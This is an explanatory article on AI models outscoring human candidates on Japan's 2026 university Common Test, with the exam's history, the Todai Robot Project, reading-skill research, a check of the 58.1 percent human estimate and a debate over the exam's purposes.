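# AI outscoring human candidates on Japan's 2026 university entrance exam, and the debate over exams and education

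## Japan's unified entrance exam and earlier machine scores, to 2025

The Common Test for University Admissions is Japan's unified, machine-marked university entrance exam, which about half a million people apply to sit each January. In January 2026, the Tokyo company LifePrompt gave that year's exam to three AI models. Each averaged above 90 percent across 15 subjects, compared with an estimated 58.1 percent for human candidates. Japanese teenagers prepare for the exam for years and universities use it to select students, so the scores started a debate about what it measures and whether it is still worth the effort.

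### Who sits the exam, and what is in it

In total, 496,237 people applied for the 2026 exam, according to *共通テスト志願者数は昨年並みの49.6万人！* (2025), a bulletin from the education publisher Obunsha. Of these, 420,311 were in their last year of high school and 71,310 had already left, many of them trying again for a university place. About 464,000 people took the exam. The final-year applicants made up 44.1 percent of their year group, according to Obunsha's later review, *2026年共通テストの結果を総まとめ！* (2026). Since more than half of Japan's final-year pupils do not apply, the exam's average score describes people who want to go to university and chose this route.

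The National Center for University Entrance Examinations, the public body in charge of the exam, lists 21 subjects in its implementation guidelines, *令和８年度大学入学者選抜に係る大学入学共通テスト実施要項* (2025), which it issues under an outline from the education ministry. The subjects are Japanese, which covers modern texts, classical Japanese and classical Chinese; six options in geography, history and civics; three in mathematics; five in science; five foreign languages; and informatics, a course on computing and data that joined the exam in 2025. The selection rules allow each candidate to take at most nine, and the education company Benesse assumed a maximum of eight in its seminar for applicants, *共通テスト徹底解剖セミナー2025* (2025).

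Japanese lasts 90 minutes and carries 200 marks. English also carries 200, half for 80 minutes of reading and half for 30 minutes of listening. Each mathematics paper lasts 70 minutes and carries 100 marks, and most other subjects last 60 minutes and carry 100. A candidate taking eight subjects is usually marked out of 1,000. The questions are mainly multiple choice, and candidates fill in an answer sheet that a machine reads. Universities supply the halls, the invigilators and some of the question writers, while the National Center prints the papers and marks the answers. It also publishes the questions, the answer key and the marks for each question soon after the exam, so an outside company can grade a chatbot within days.

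The guidelines begin by saying that the exam's purpose is to judge how far applicants have achieved the basic learning of high school and whether they have the abilities that university study requires. In each subject, question-setters must give weight to thinking, judgment and expression as well as to knowledge and skills. Universities may use the scores as they see fit, as one part of a broader judgment of each applicant's ability, motivation and aptitude. Most universities use the scores to rank applicants, which this passage does not mention.

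For a ministry panel on admissions, Yamamoto (2020), of the National Center, classified achievement tests by purpose. Surveys are used to find tendencies in a group, qualifying exams to judge whether an individual has reached a standard, and competitive exams to rank individuals. Yamamoto called for three properties in every test. Validity is how well the score captures the trait it is meant to measure, and reliability is how stable the score is. Discrimination is how well a right or wrong answer to one question predicts the candidate's general level. Analysts check discrimination by splitting the candidates into five equal groups by total score and plotting the share of each group that got the question right. The more steeply that share rises from the weakest group to the strongest, the better the question discriminates, so a question that every candidate gets wrong does not discriminate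 at all. Discrimination concerns only the spread of human candidates, so a question that every AI model answers correctly may still separate 18-year-olds very well.

### From a score to a university place

According to the Inquirer, 813 universities, colleges and junior colleges use the results. Some private universities admit students on the Common Test alone. Most national universities combine it with a second-stage exam, which each university sets itself and which often requires written answers. Applicants usually prepare one to three subject areas for that exam, sometimes with an essay. The main round in 2026 began on 25 February. The education ministry's *令和８年度国公立大学入学者選抜確定志願状況* (2026) reports that about 180,000 people applied for some 63,000 places at national universities in that round, or 2.8 per place.

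If too many people apply, the most sought-after universities also use the January Common Test scores to decide who may sit their own exams. In 2025, 36 universities screened applicants this way in the main round and turned away 4,459 people, 893 of them at the University of Tokyo, according to *２０２５年度大学入学共通テストの振り返りと、今後の指導に向けたポイント* (2025) in VIEW next, a magazine for high-school teachers.

Candidates have to choose where to apply without knowing their official marks. The National Center sends the 2026 scores to universities from 3 February but shows them to candidates only in April, when the second-stage exams are over. Until then, candidates can use estimates from cram schools, private companies that prepare pupils for entrance exams and run mock exams through the year. After the Common Test, candidates mark their own answers against the published key and send their totals to the cram schools.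 The cram schools pool these totals to estimate the national averages and a borderline score for each university course, at which they put the chance of admission at 50 percent. Families and teachers use these estimates to plan applications, and newspapers quote them within days of the exam.

### From the 1979 exam to the Common Test

National and public universities first shared a common exam in 1979. Its model was a 1971 report by the Central Council for Education, which advises the education ministry. In *中央教育審議会の「46 答申」における大学入試の共通試験制度構想の形成過程に関する考察*, Nakamura examined the minutes and handouts of the committees behind that report and found that members doubted whether the grades high schools gave their own pupils were objective or valid. A common exam offered universities a measure that did not depend on any one school's marking.

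Private universities did not take part in the 1979 exam. The National Center Test replaced it in 1990, and any university, public or private, could use the scores and require only the subjects it wanted. The test ran for thirty years and was entirely machine-marked throughout.

The pressure to replace it came from a wider plan. The Central Council for Education's *新しい時代にふさわしい高大接続の実現に向けた高等学校教育、大学教育、大学入学者選抜の一体的改革について* (2014) proposed reforming high-school teaching, university teaching and admissions together, with a new test as part of the plan. Watanabe's *大学入試改革のねらいとその実際について* explains that the reformers wanted all three to serve Japanese policy's "three elements of academic ability": knowledge and skills; thinking, judgment and expression; and a willingness to learn independently and with others. Multiple-choice questions seemed poorly suited to assessing much of that, so the ministry planned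 two changes. Private English tests would assess speaking and writing as well as reading and listening, and the Japanese and mathematics papers would include questions with written answers.

The minister postponed the English tests on 1 November 2019 and dropped the written answers on 17 December, about a year before the first exam, and neither was introduced. Marking was one obstacle. Before the plan was dropped, Shirai, an official of the National Center, told an audience that everybody knew how hard it would be for a private contractor to mark 500,000 scripts in 20 days. The National Center had considered using statistics to remove the less accurate markers and grouping similar answers for a second check, but Shirai conceded that marking everything without mistakes would still be difficult. Otsuka (2020), in *共通試験の課題と今後への期待*, attributed the collapse to a lack of proper discussion among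 specialists before the decisions, and listed the work that remained, including better machine-marked questions and a possible move to computers.

The Common Test that began in January 2021 therefore kept the reform's aim of testing thinking but lost both of its new tools. Its question-setters had to do this with machine-marked questions, so they used longer passages and several texts side by side, among other methods, a style that some critics now find too hard. This matters a good deal to the 2026 debate because the exam is officially meant to test more than recall, which would be easy for a machine with a large memory.

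### The Todai Robot Project

In 2011, the National Institute of Informatics, a public research institute in Tokyo, began the Todai Robot Project to build software that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam ("Todai" is short for the university's name). In *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (NII Today, 2013), the institute described the exam as a way to reunite the field of AI, which had split into specialties since the 1980s. The team aimed to score highly on the National Center Test by 2016 and pass the university's own exam by 2021. Noriko Arai, the mathematician who led the project, has also described it as a search for what AI could not do.

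The team reported its results as deviation scores (*hensachi*), the figure by which Japanese pupils, parents and cram schools compare almost everything. A deviation score places a candidate relative to the others who took the same test:

deviation score = 50 + 10 × (candidate's mark − average mark) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the marks spread around the average. On a test with an average of 60 marks and a standard deviation of 20, a candidate with 74 marks is 14 marks, or 0.7 standard deviations, above the average, and so has a deviation score of 57. If the marks follow a bell curve, that candidate scored higher than about three-quarters of the candidates.

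The Todai Robot's overall score also stalled at about 57. It reached 57.8 on a mock National Center Test in 2015, with scores above 60 in mathematics and world history, Univ Journal reported, and another year of work did not raise the overall figure. The software did improve in some subjects. On a mock of the University of Tokyo's written mathematics exam for science applicants, it worked from the question text to a finished answer without human help, solved four of the six problems and earned a deviation score of 76.2, according to Univ Journal's 2016 report. Few human applicants score that high. But in November 2016 the team gave up on getting the software into the University of Tokyo. Arai told reporters that AI was weak at questions that need "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum" (The Japan Times, 2016).

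Arai and her colleagues judged that the software was by then good enough to get into more than half of Japan's universities, though they did not think it understood what it was doing. For essay questions, it searched textbooks and Wikipedia, picked out sentences, put them in order and polished the result, and its essays were better than most pupils'. This troubled Arai more than the failure did, because a program that could not read was beating most of the candidates, which made her question how well they could read.

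### Arai's reading test

To find out, Arai's team built a test of basic reading and gave it to pupils in the first three years of secondary school. *Reading Skill Test to Diagnose Basic Language Skills in Comparison to Machines* (Arai, Todo and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. Nearly all the questions are based on sentences in approved textbooks, and the rest on definitions in textbooks or dictionaries. The answer is in the sentence, so a pupil needs little knowledge beyond the vocabulary. Each pupil took three of the six kinds of question, chosen at random, and had four minutes for each kind to answer as many randomly drawn questions as possible.

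The sample was 1,758 pupils at six public junior high schools in one city, with 613 in grade 7 (the first year of junior high), 537 in grade 8 and 608 in grade 9. The table covers grades 7 and 9.

| What the pupil has to do | Correct answers, grade 7 | Correct answers, grade 9 | Pupils no better than guessing, grade 7 | Pupils no better than guessing, grade 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out which words in a sentence belong together | 61% | 70% | 38% | 19% |
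| Tell what a pronoun or an omitted noun refers to | 61% | 74% | 37% | 11% |
| Judge whether two sentences mean the same | 73% | 80% | 11% | 2% |
| Decide what follows from a sentence | 55% | 62% | 66% | 42% |
| Match a sentence to the right figures or tables | 28% | 38% | 52% | 26% |
| Apply a definition to examples | 25% | 38% | 58% | 31% |

Pupils did surprisingly badly on some questions. One gave a textbook sentence about religions and asked which of four options fitted a gap. A third of the grade 9 pupils got it wrong, although the sentence contained the answer, Christianity. Another described a circle that passes through the origin and touches the x-axis, and asked for the matching picture. Only 28 percent of grade 8 pupils chose correctly, though they had learned every term in it the year before. When the team shortened the description to a circle through the origin, half of the grade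 9 pupils still got it wrong. The city's schools had the best results in their prefecture on the 2016 national achievement tests.

Arai concluded that pupils who match words without taking in the meaning read much as the machine did and will be the easiest to replace. The same summer, the research institute NIRA (2017) published a similar proposal to shift Japanese lessons toward logical reading, because people would keep the jobs that require understanding context and many pupils were not learning to read well enough for them. To apply the idea in schools, Arai's team worked with Itabashi, a ward of Tokyo, and the nearby city of Toda on ways to train reading from first to ninth grade, as Arai (2022) reported at the end of the grant in *テーラーメード教育開発を支援するための学習者の読解認知特性診断テストの開発*.

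The phrase "no better than guessing" can mislead. Arai and colleagues put a pupil in that group if the pupil's share of correct answers was not significantly above chance, and with only four minutes per kind of question, a pupil may not answer many. Suppose a pupil answers eight questions with three options each. The pupil needs six right to clear the usual 5 percent threshold. A pupil whose true success rate is 55 percent, the grade 7 average for inference, would get fewer than six right almost four times in five, even though that rate is well above the 33 percent expected from guessing. Arai and colleagues do not report how many questions each pupil answered, so this is an illustration, but it shows how a large "guessing" group can appear in a class where most pupils understand something. Slow, careful readers would be especially likely to be placed in it. The average scores and the results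 on single questions are also poor, and they are firmer evidence than the headline shares.

A pupil may also choose a wrong option with confidence, not by guessing but from a mistaken belief about what the sentence means, and that calls for a different remedy. Arai's team evidently saw the problem, because by the end of the grant it had devised a statistical model to detect wrong answers that came from mistaken beliefs. Scores rose with age, and scores on the six kinds of question mostly correlated above 0.5, so they seem to reflect something in common. But the sample came from a single city, and in 2017 the team had yet to compare scores with the pupils' school achievement, so it was unclear what the test predicted.

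The comparison with machines is the weakest part. It covers only one of the six skills, working out which words belong together, and the machine was a standard program for analysing Japanese grammar, not the Todai Robot. The program got 66 percent of the questions right, between the grade 7 and grade 9 averages. Arai and colleagues called the comparison preliminary because the program had been trained only on newspaper text, not textbooks, and they expected a retrained program to do better.

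Arai's argument combines two separate claims. The first, that many Japanese teenagers cannot reliably read their own textbooks, is unaffected by later developments in AI. The second is that comprehension would remain a human advantage, so better reading would protect pupils from competition with machines. Arai based this forecast on the machines of 2016, and it held for less than a decade, at least on exam questions.

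### ChatGPT's scores in 2024 and 2025

LifePrompt first tested ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, on the Common Test in July 2023 and has repeated the exercise every January since. On the subjects that applicants to the University of Tokyo's Human Sciences I course typically take, ChatGPT earned 66 percent of the available marks in 2024 and 91 percent in 2025, according to the Inquirer. ReseMom (2025), an education news site, put the rise at 24.4 percentage points. The 2025 papers may have been slightly easier, since VIEW next also reported higher expected averages for human candidates, but a gain that large in one year is mostly due to the model. *共通テストで示されたAIの圧倒的な能力*, an article in the business magazine Toyo Keizai, presents these results as a continuation of progress from the Todai Robot's 57. AI did improve, but the 57 measured standing among candidates and the 66 was a share of the marks, so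 the difference between them doesn't measure the improvement. In October 2025, LifePrompt's chief executive, Satoshi Endo, advised Tokyo's education council that people should get used to AI and take basic schooling seriously, especially Japanese and mathematics (Endo, 2025, *AI時代の組織の形と身につけていくべき能力*). He reasoned that people who work with AI must be able to express their thoughts to it clearly and question what it tells them. His advice was similar to Arai's earlier call for better reading, although she had made hers because the machine could not understand.

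## January 2026: the AI scores and the human average of 58.1

The 2026 Common Test took place on 17 and 18 January. On 20 January, the financial daily Nikkei published the results of an experiment with LifePrompt in which three AI models answered the test's questions in 15 subjects. OpenAI's ChatGPT, using GPT-5.2 Thinking, averaged 96.9 percent and got full marks in nine subjects. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 91.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 about 91. Reports abroad gave the human average of 58.1 alongside these scores. *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Bursa, took the human average from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which had taken it from Nikkei.

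### How the models took the exam

LifePrompt blocked access to search engines, so ChatGPT had to rely on what it had learned in training, according to a Kyodo News story in Japan Today. Without the block, a model might have found the answers online, since the National Center publishes the answer key so soon after the exam. Toyo Keizai's *AIも間違えた2026共通テストの問題。生成AIが得意の数学で満点を取れなかった理由を東大院生が解説* (2026) notes that Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December. Both launches came before the exam, so the training data could not have included the answers. It may still have included some of the novels and classical works quoted in the Japanese language test.

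Nikkei timed each model from when the questions were entered to when the answers appeared. The South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo reported that Gemini and Claude took about four minutes on their quickest subjects and about 20 on mathematics or Japanese, while ChatGPT took two to three times as long. ChatGPT may therefore have spent up to an hour on papers for which human candidates have 70 or 90 minutes.

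Neither Dong-A Ilbo nor Segye Ilbo, in *日 대입시험서 챗GPT 9과목 ‘만점’…제미나이 꺾었다*, reported whether the models received the questions as typed text or as images of the pages. They probably received at least some images, because Segye Ilbo mentions mistakes over the colouring of Japan's 47 prefectures on a map. Segye Ilbo gives ChatGPT 96.5 percent for English as a whole and Dong-A Ilbo gives it 97 for reading, which implies 96 for listening. It is less clear whether LifePrompt played the model the recording, as candidates heard it, or pasted in the script, which would have made the listening test a second reading test.

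The scores also seem to come from a single attempt at each paper, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day or with other settings. In LifePrompt's test, ChatGPT got full marks in both of the main mathematics papers. Toyo Keizai's article describes a separate trial that January in which ChatGPT-5.2 did not get full marks in mathematics. Another run could well have changed ChatGPT's average by a point or so, which is small compared with its lead of almost 40 points over the human average.

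Newer models have since superseded all three. By 3 March, Nagase (2026), the company behind the Toshin cram schools, was using Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, alongside GPT-5.2, in its own trial. Nagase used the University of Tokyo's second-stage exam, not the January papers, so its results do not update the January averages. A rerun of the January papers would be harder to interpret now, because later models may have been trained on the questions and the key. It could also show little improvement over ChatGPT, which lost only 3.1 percent of the marks.

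### Who estimated 58.1, and from what

Segye Ilbo puts the human average at 60 percent and attributes the figure to Kawaijuku, one of Japan's largest cram schools. Dong-A Ilbo also gives about 60, from a cram school it does not name. Both South Korean newspapers were summarising the Nikkei article from which Xinhua took 58.1, so their figure is probably 58.1 rounded up.

Nikkei printed the estimate on 20 January, before any official average existed. The National Center released its first count on 21 January and its final one on 5 February. In a press release of 6 January, Kawaijuku said it would analyse the questions and forecast each subject's average on the exam days, then, from 21 January, publish borderline scores based on candidates' self-marked totals. Kawaijuku, its competitor Sundai, and Benesse all issued final forecasts of the averages before the first official count, according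 to Toyo Keizai's *共通テスト2026｢平均点ダウン｣は理系にダメージ* (2026).

The 58.1 was therefore a forecast. It may have been based only on the judgment of teachers who had read the questions, or also on the first self-marked scores. Many later accounts dropped the word "estimated". The forecast can be checked against the official results.

### Checking the estimate against the official averages

The check requires a list of the 15 subjects. News reports name twelve: Japanese, the two main mathematics papers, English, geography, Japanese history, politics and economics, physics, chemistry, basic physics, basic biology, and informatics. The other three are assumed here to be world history, basic chemistry, and basic earth science. The "basic" science papers are short and worth 50 marks each. Candidates take them in pairs, and most who do are applying for humanities courses.

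The table gives the National Center's final figures for these subjects, as Obunsha published them. The last column shows the minimum mark for roughly the top 4 percent of candidates.

| Subject | Candidates | Marks available | Average mark | Score rate | Top 4% began at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 438,156 | 200 | 116.37 | 58.2% | 171 |
| Mathematics I and A | 343,000 | 100 | 47.20 | 47.2% | 82 |
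| Mathematics II, B and C | 317,586 | 100 | 54.52 | 54.5% | 92 |
| English | 455,114 (reading) | 200 | 117.46 | 58.7% | 97 in reading, 87 in listening |
| Geography | 143,237 | 100 | 61.87 | 61.9% | 86 |
| Japanese history | 124,431 | 100 | 62.29 | 62.3% | 91 |
| World history | 78,710 | 100 | 60.88 | 60.9% | 88 |
| Politics and economics | 143,238 | 100 | 63.59 | 63.6% | 91 |
| Physics | 145,203 | 100 | 45.55 | 45.6% | 81 |
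| Chemistry | 181,584 | 100 | 56.86 | 56.9% | 94 |
| Basic physics | 18,486 | 50 | 34.68 | 69.4% | 50 |
| Basic chemistry | 89,094 | 50 | 28.58 | 57.2% | 46 |
| Basic biology | 114,187 | 50 | 36.46 | 72.9% | 50 |
| Basic earth science | 48,438 | 50 | 28.17 | 56.3% | 43 |
| Informatics | 305,202 | 100 | 56.59 | 56.6% | 85 |

The average marks add up to 871.07 and the marks available to 1,500:

871.07 ÷ 1,500 = 58.07 percent

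Rounded to one decimal place, that matches the published 58.1. The exact match must be partly luck, since the estimate used forecasts and the list includes three guesses. The result is 57.7 with biology in place of world history, and 58.8 if every subject counts equally regardless of its marks.

ChatGPT's scores suggest that Nikkei weighted the subjects by the number of marks available in each. ChatGPT got full marks in nine subjects, 90 percent in Japanese, 96.5 in English, 91 in geography and 97 in Japanese history. The other two subjects have no published score. If all 15 counted equally, those two would have to average about 89.5 percent to bring the total to 96.9 percent, but LifePrompt told Kyodo that Japanese was ChatGPT's worst subject. With weighting, the two need only have lost seven or eight marks between them, which is much easier to believe.

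The phrase "15 of 21 subjects" in the Xinhua version is also doubtful. The official list of 21 treats the four basic sciences as a single subject, whereas the newspapers list basic physics and basic biology separately, so the 15 and the 21 seem to come from different ways of counting. The official list can also yield 15 subjects if the four foreign languages other than English, the elementary mathematics paper and the combined paper in geography, history and civics are left out. Those 15 average 57.1. Bursa also calls the 15 subjects the most popular, which cannot be strictly true if they include basic physics, since three times as many people took biology.

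All these versions fall between 57 and 59, so Kawaijuku's forecast was sound whichever list Nikkei used. It was apparently closer to the final averages than the first official count was. The averages from that count, published in Obunsha's bulletin of 21 January, come to 60.3 percent for the subjects in the table. The count covered only part of the answer sheets, including about 43 percent of those for the Japanese test, and most averages fell once the National Center included the rest. The final averages are raw marks. The National Center adjusts scores when two comparable subjects end up at least 20 marks apart, or 15 under an extra condition, but the widest such gap in 2026 was 11.31, between chemistry and physics.

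### Why no candidate scored 58.1 on these subjects

No candidate could have taken all 15 subjects. The limit is nine, with no more than two from geography, history and civics, and the list above includes four from that group. According to Obunsha, about 270,000 people, or nearly 60 percent of candidates, took eight or more subjects in 2026, and just under a fifth took exactly three. The 58.1 figure is therefore an average of 15 subject averages, each from a different group of people.

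Those groups differ considerably. Almost everybody takes English (97.8 percent of candidates) and Japanese (94.5 percent), while about two-thirds take informatics and under a third take physics. Among candidates who took two advanced sciences, three-quarters combined physics with chemistry, the usual choice for science and engineering. Basic biology draws mainly on humanities applicants. The physics paper was harder than the basic biology paper, so its lower average (45.6 percent, against 72.9 percent) does not mean that the physics candidates were weaker. Obunsha describes the physics paper as full of questions seldom found in textbooks or workbooks, and its average was the lowest for physics since the National Center Test began in 1990.

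Adding up subject averages can also misstate how a real candidate does. The national averages for a typical science applicant's eight subjects (Japanese, English, two mathematics papers, geography, physics, chemistry and informatics) add up to 556 marks out of 1,000. A bulletin for pupils from Maebashi Girls' High School (2026) lists what appear to be national averages for candidates who took a full set of eight subjects: 603 for science applicants and 596 for humanities applicants. For humanities, the averages for the most common subject choices add up to 583.

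The likely reason is that people who prepare eight subjects are generally stronger in English, Japanese and mathematics than those who take only two or three. The national average in each subject includes both groups. Candidates who sit a full set therefore average about 60 percent, which represents a real candidate's result better than 58.1 does. Using that figure reduces ChatGPT's lead only slightly, from 38.8 points to about 37.

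Obunsha measures the exam's overall difficulty by averaging the subjects within each area, weighted by number of candidates, and then adding up seven of these averages, worth 900 marks in total. On this measure the 2026 average was 56.6 percent, down from 59.5 in 2025. The average fell by 12.67 marks in informatics and by 10.30 out of 200 in Japanese, and the first mathematics paper fell to its second-lowest average on record. Obunsha had expected some decline, because averages tend to be high in the first year of a new curriculum, as 2025 was. ChatGPT improved from 91 to 97 percent while the exam became harder for people.

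### Two descriptions of the same 97 percent

Reports differ on what that improvement measures. In Kyodo's story in Japan Today, the 66, 91 and 97 percent all refer to the subjects for the University of Tokyo's Human Sciences I course, and the 97 percent across 15 subjects is a separate result. Bursa and the South Korean newspapers, which follow Nikkei, present the series as ChatGPT's average in each year's exam and don't mention a particular course. Toyo Keizai's *正答率97％！ 最新｢GPT-5.2｣が大学入学共通テストでたたき出した"驚愕の数字"が示唆する《AI脅威論》では済まされない現実* (2026) likewise puts the 96.9 for 15 subjects alongside the early score of about 66.

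Kyodo's version is more specific and probably right. The discrepancy makes little difference for 2026, because ChatGPT's score rounds to 97 on either set of subjects. It could matter more for earlier years, when the model was weaker and its results may have varied more by subject. In the 2024 test, according to Dong-A Ilbo, Gemini scored 43 percent and Claude 51, so both roughly doubled their scores in two years.

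### How the models compare with the strongest candidates

ChatGPT's lead of 38.8 points is over the average candidate. Kyodo also gave a much more demanding comparison, with the borderline score for Human Sciences I (also translated as Humanities I), at which a candidate has an even chance of admission. Kawaijuku put that score at 89 percent, and ChatGPT scored 97 percent on the usual subjects for the course. On an exam marked out of 1,000, that is a lead of 80 marks over the borderline candidate, compared with nearly 400 over the average one.

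The 89 percent borderline was provisional too, as Kyodo reported it a day before Kawaijuku was due to publish its borderlines. Some applicants to the course will have scored well above it. Gemini and Claude, at about 91 percent, appear to clear it narrowly, but their averages cover all 15 subjects, and the published figures don't show how either did on the Human Sciences I set of subjects.

The official results are given subject by subject, so they don't show how many candidates averaged above 90 percent over a full set, but they do allow a rough upper limit. The National Center sorts the candidates in each subject into nine bands, called stanines, and the highest band holds about 4 percent of them. A humanities applicant who just reached the top band in every subject (Japanese, both parts of English, two mathematics papers, Japanese history, politics and economics, a pair of basic sciences,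 and informatics) would score 888 out of 1,000, almost exactly the Tokyo borderline. Few people are that strong in everything, since a candidate in the top 4 percent for mathematics may rank lower in Japanese. The share averaging 90 percent or more was therefore probably well below 4 percent, which would put all three models ahead of nearly every human candidate overall.

ChatGPT's results are less uniform in single subjects. Its 90 percent in Japanese, or 180 marks, is comfortably inside the top band, as are its 91 in geography and 97 in Japanese history, but its 97 in English reading is barely inside it. In basic physics the top band began at the full 50 marks, so ChatGPT's perfect score could only match the best human candidates.

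Gemini's 81 percent in physics was also just enough for the top band because human candidates found the exam so hard, though Segye Ilbo reported physics as a weak subject for the model. Gemini's 82 in geography was one band lower. Claude's 72 in geography was three bands below the top. About 33,000 people, roughly 23 percent of those who took geography, beat Claude by scoring 75 or more.

The bands also allow an estimate of deviation scores, the measure on which the Todai Robot had stalled at about 57. If marks follow a bell curve, the top band starts 1.75 standard deviations above the average and the bottom band ends 1.75 below it. In Japanese, ChatGPT's weakest subject, those limits are about 112 marks apart, so one standard deviation is about 32 marks. ChatGPT's 180 was 64 marks, or two standard deviations, above the average, which gives a deviation score of about 70. The same method gives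 Claude about 56 in geography, so its standing among human candidates in that subject was about the same as the robot's overall standing a decade earlier. This comparison is loose because the robot's 57 came from a mock exam with different candidates.

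## January and February 2026: first reactions, and whether the exam still has a purpose

The first comments on the scores were about the AI itself. On 20 January, Satoshi Endo of LifePrompt attributed ChatGPT's full marks in mathematics to better processing and reading. He was less impressed by its 90 percent in Japanese, saying the model "still cannot adequately organize information written in Japanese", according to Japan Today. ChatGPT's mark in Japanese was comfortably within the top 4 percent, so hardly any human candidate could meet that standard either.

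The graduate student who tested GPT-5.2 for Toyo Keizai on the mathematics paper wanted to know whether a model this good at reasoning could be useful in Japanese classrooms. On 21 January, the philosopher Kohei Saito and the social entrepreneur Toshiki Abe discussed the results on TV Asahi's morning programme.

A commentary in Toyo Keizai on 1 February came closer to the exam itself. AI had already overtaken people in many kinds of intellectual work, the commentary argued, and the January scores showed that it was now far ahead in the very abilities that the Common Test tries to measure. It takes only a little more to turn this into a case against the exam:

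1. Every question on the exam has a known answer.
2. A machine can now answer such questions, quickly and at little cost.
3. People gain nothing from being able to do what a machine does quickly and cheaply.
4. Testing people on such questions is therefore pointless.

The second step is slightly too strong, because all three models still lost some marks, but scores have risen so fast that this is a weak defence of the exam. The third step is much more doubtful. Even if it were true, the conclusion would follow only if the exam existed to obtain answers, which the National Center already has. Universities, schools and families want the exam to rank applicants, certify that they have learned something and give them a reason to study. Whether it has become pointless depends on how well it still does these things.

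### Ranking applicants

This table gives invented marks for five applicants to a hypothetical course with two places. The university admits on Common Test marks alone, as some private universities do. The last row adds an AI model with ChatGPT's score rate.

| Candidate | Mark out of 1,000 | Deviation score among the five | Deviation score if the AI is counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoi | 812 | 64 | 54 | Admitted |
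| Ren | 774 | 57 | 50 | Admitted |
| Yui | 741 | 51 | 47 | Not admitted |
| Sota | 702 | 44 | 43 | Not admitted |
| Hina | 655 | 35 | 38 | Not admitted |
| AI model | 969 | – | 69 | Not an applicant |

Aoi and Ren get the places, since the AI has not applied. Including its mark in the calculation would change every candidate's deviation score but not their order, because a higher mark always gives a higher deviation score, whatever the average and the spread. Ren would drop from well above average to almost exactly average but would still have a place. In the real exam, even the deviation scores would barely change. Adding one score of 969 to those of about 464,000 candidates would raise the average by less than a thousandth of a mark.

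The exam can rank candidates only if their marks differ, and they did. *2026大学入試分析 情報* (2026), which Kenji Kaga wrote for the textbook publisher Keirinkan, examines why the average mark in informatics fell so sharply. Kaga, who teaches the subject at the cram school Kawaijuku, thought one reason was that the exam required 60 answers, up from 51 the year before. Candidates had an hour, so the increase cut their time per answer from about 70 seconds to 60. ChatGPT still got full marks, since nine more answers make little difference to a machine.

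AI could upset the ranking if a candidate used it during the exam. In the example, Yui needs only 34 more marks to overtake Ren, about a sixth of the marks on the Japanese paper. A few minutes with a hidden phone might be enough, though this would have been much less reliable in 2024, when ChatGPT scored 66 percent. The January result therefore makes invigilation more important. Access to a good AI tutor in the months before the exam may also affect the ranking, but a candidate who has learned more from a tutor, human or AI, does know more on the day.

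Anyone who wants to abolish the exam also has to say how universities should select students instead, because national universities would still have far more applicants than places. Applicants could use AI to write essays at home, though it would not help them in a lottery.

This does not make the Common Test a good way to choose students. A 100-metre race would also rank five applicants, and it still shows who runs fastest even though cars are faster, but no university would use it to admit law students. The example shows only that the AI's score is not evidence against the test's ranking of applicants. The critics have more to say about whether that ranking rewards the right thing.

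### Certifying that a person has learned something

Candidates sit the exam alone and under supervision, so their marks are as good a guide to their ability as they were before ChatGPT succeeded on the same paper. Its success does weaken the evidence from work that pupils do at home, where they can use it.

*宿題をやっても学力が伸びないのはなぜ？* (Toyo Keizai, 2026) describes how a pupil can use AI to complete English homework while reading almost no English. The teacher sets a difficult passage and lets the class look up words they don't know. The pupil pastes the whole passage into ChatGPT, reads the Japanese translation and answers the questions from that. In January 2026 the uniform maker Kanko surveyed 1,200 junior-high and high-school pupils, as nippon.com reported in *生成式人工智能，成为多数日本学生的学习好帮手*. About a fifth said they had AI give them the answers, and about a fifth had it do their calculations. More than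 60 percent used it for ideas on how to approach a problem or organise a piece of writing. The pupils were reporting their own use, and some may have been reluctant to admit that AI gave them answers or did their calculations.

In a study released in June 2026, researchers at Stockholm University and the University of Hong Kong tracked the homework and exam marks of 26,811 students for 30 months. After students began to use generative AI, their homework marks rose by 18 percent and their exam marks fell by 20 percent, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI로 숙제하니 점수 18%↑…그런데 시험 성적은 20% 곤두박질* (2026). If the students chose when to start, the fall may not be entirely due to AI, since a student who is losing interest in a course might both turn to a chatbot and revise less. But the cause hardly matters for certification, because a teacher who saw only the homework would have concluded that these students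 were improving.

Some Japanese teachers had already noticed the problem. In the April 2026 issue of *Career Guidance*, Recruit's magazine for high-school teachers, one wrote that having pupils submit written work for a mark was starting to seem meaningless, and wanted to know how to assess what pupils had thought out and expressed for themselves. A supervised exam is one way to do this, so in this respect the January result strengthens the case for exams, though a machine-marked exam can test only part of what the teacher wants to assess.

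Even apart from AI, the Common Test was never an ideal certificate, because it has no pass mark and its difficulty changes from year to year. A score of 60 in informatics was nine marks below the average in 2025 and three above it in 2026. Universities can ignore this when they rank applicants who all sat the same papers, but it makes it hard to tell from a score whether someone has mastered the school course, since 60 marks may reflect different amounts of knowledge in different years.

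AI weakens the certificate in one respect. The exam certifies what people can do unaided, and many of them will go on to study and work with AI. Two candidates who score 60 and 90 percent on their own could both hand in work worth 97 percent with ChatGPT's help. An employer who saw only the assisted work might not be able to tell them apart until the model made a mistake and one of them noticed. The unaided score still helps predict which of them would notice, but it may be a weaker guide than it used to be to the quality of their everyday work.

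### Giving pupils a reason to study

The exam also gives many pupils a reason to study. The best evidence comes from *子どもの生活と学びに関する親子調査2025*, a survey that the Benesse Educational Research and Development Institute runs every year with the University of Tokyo. In the summer of 2025, 1,927 high-school pupils or their parents replied. The table shows the share of pupils who said each statement applied to them.

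| Statement | 2016 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I study because I want to get into the university of my choice | 77.7% | 77.6% | 78.9% |
| I study because I enjoy learning new things | 54.3% | 58.9% | 63.8% |
| I study because I don't want teachers or parents to scold me | 35.3% | 42.4% | 53.8% |
| I don't feel like studying | 51.4% | 55.4% | 66.6% |
| I don't know what I am studying for | 36.7% | 39.5% | 47.0% |

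Of the nine reasons listed, pupils most often chose getting into university, just ahead of getting the job they wanted (74.3 percent). The share choosing university barely changed in nine years, while the share who did not know what they were studying for rose by ten points. These results are compatible, because a pupil can work hard for an exam without knowing what the material is good for afterwards.

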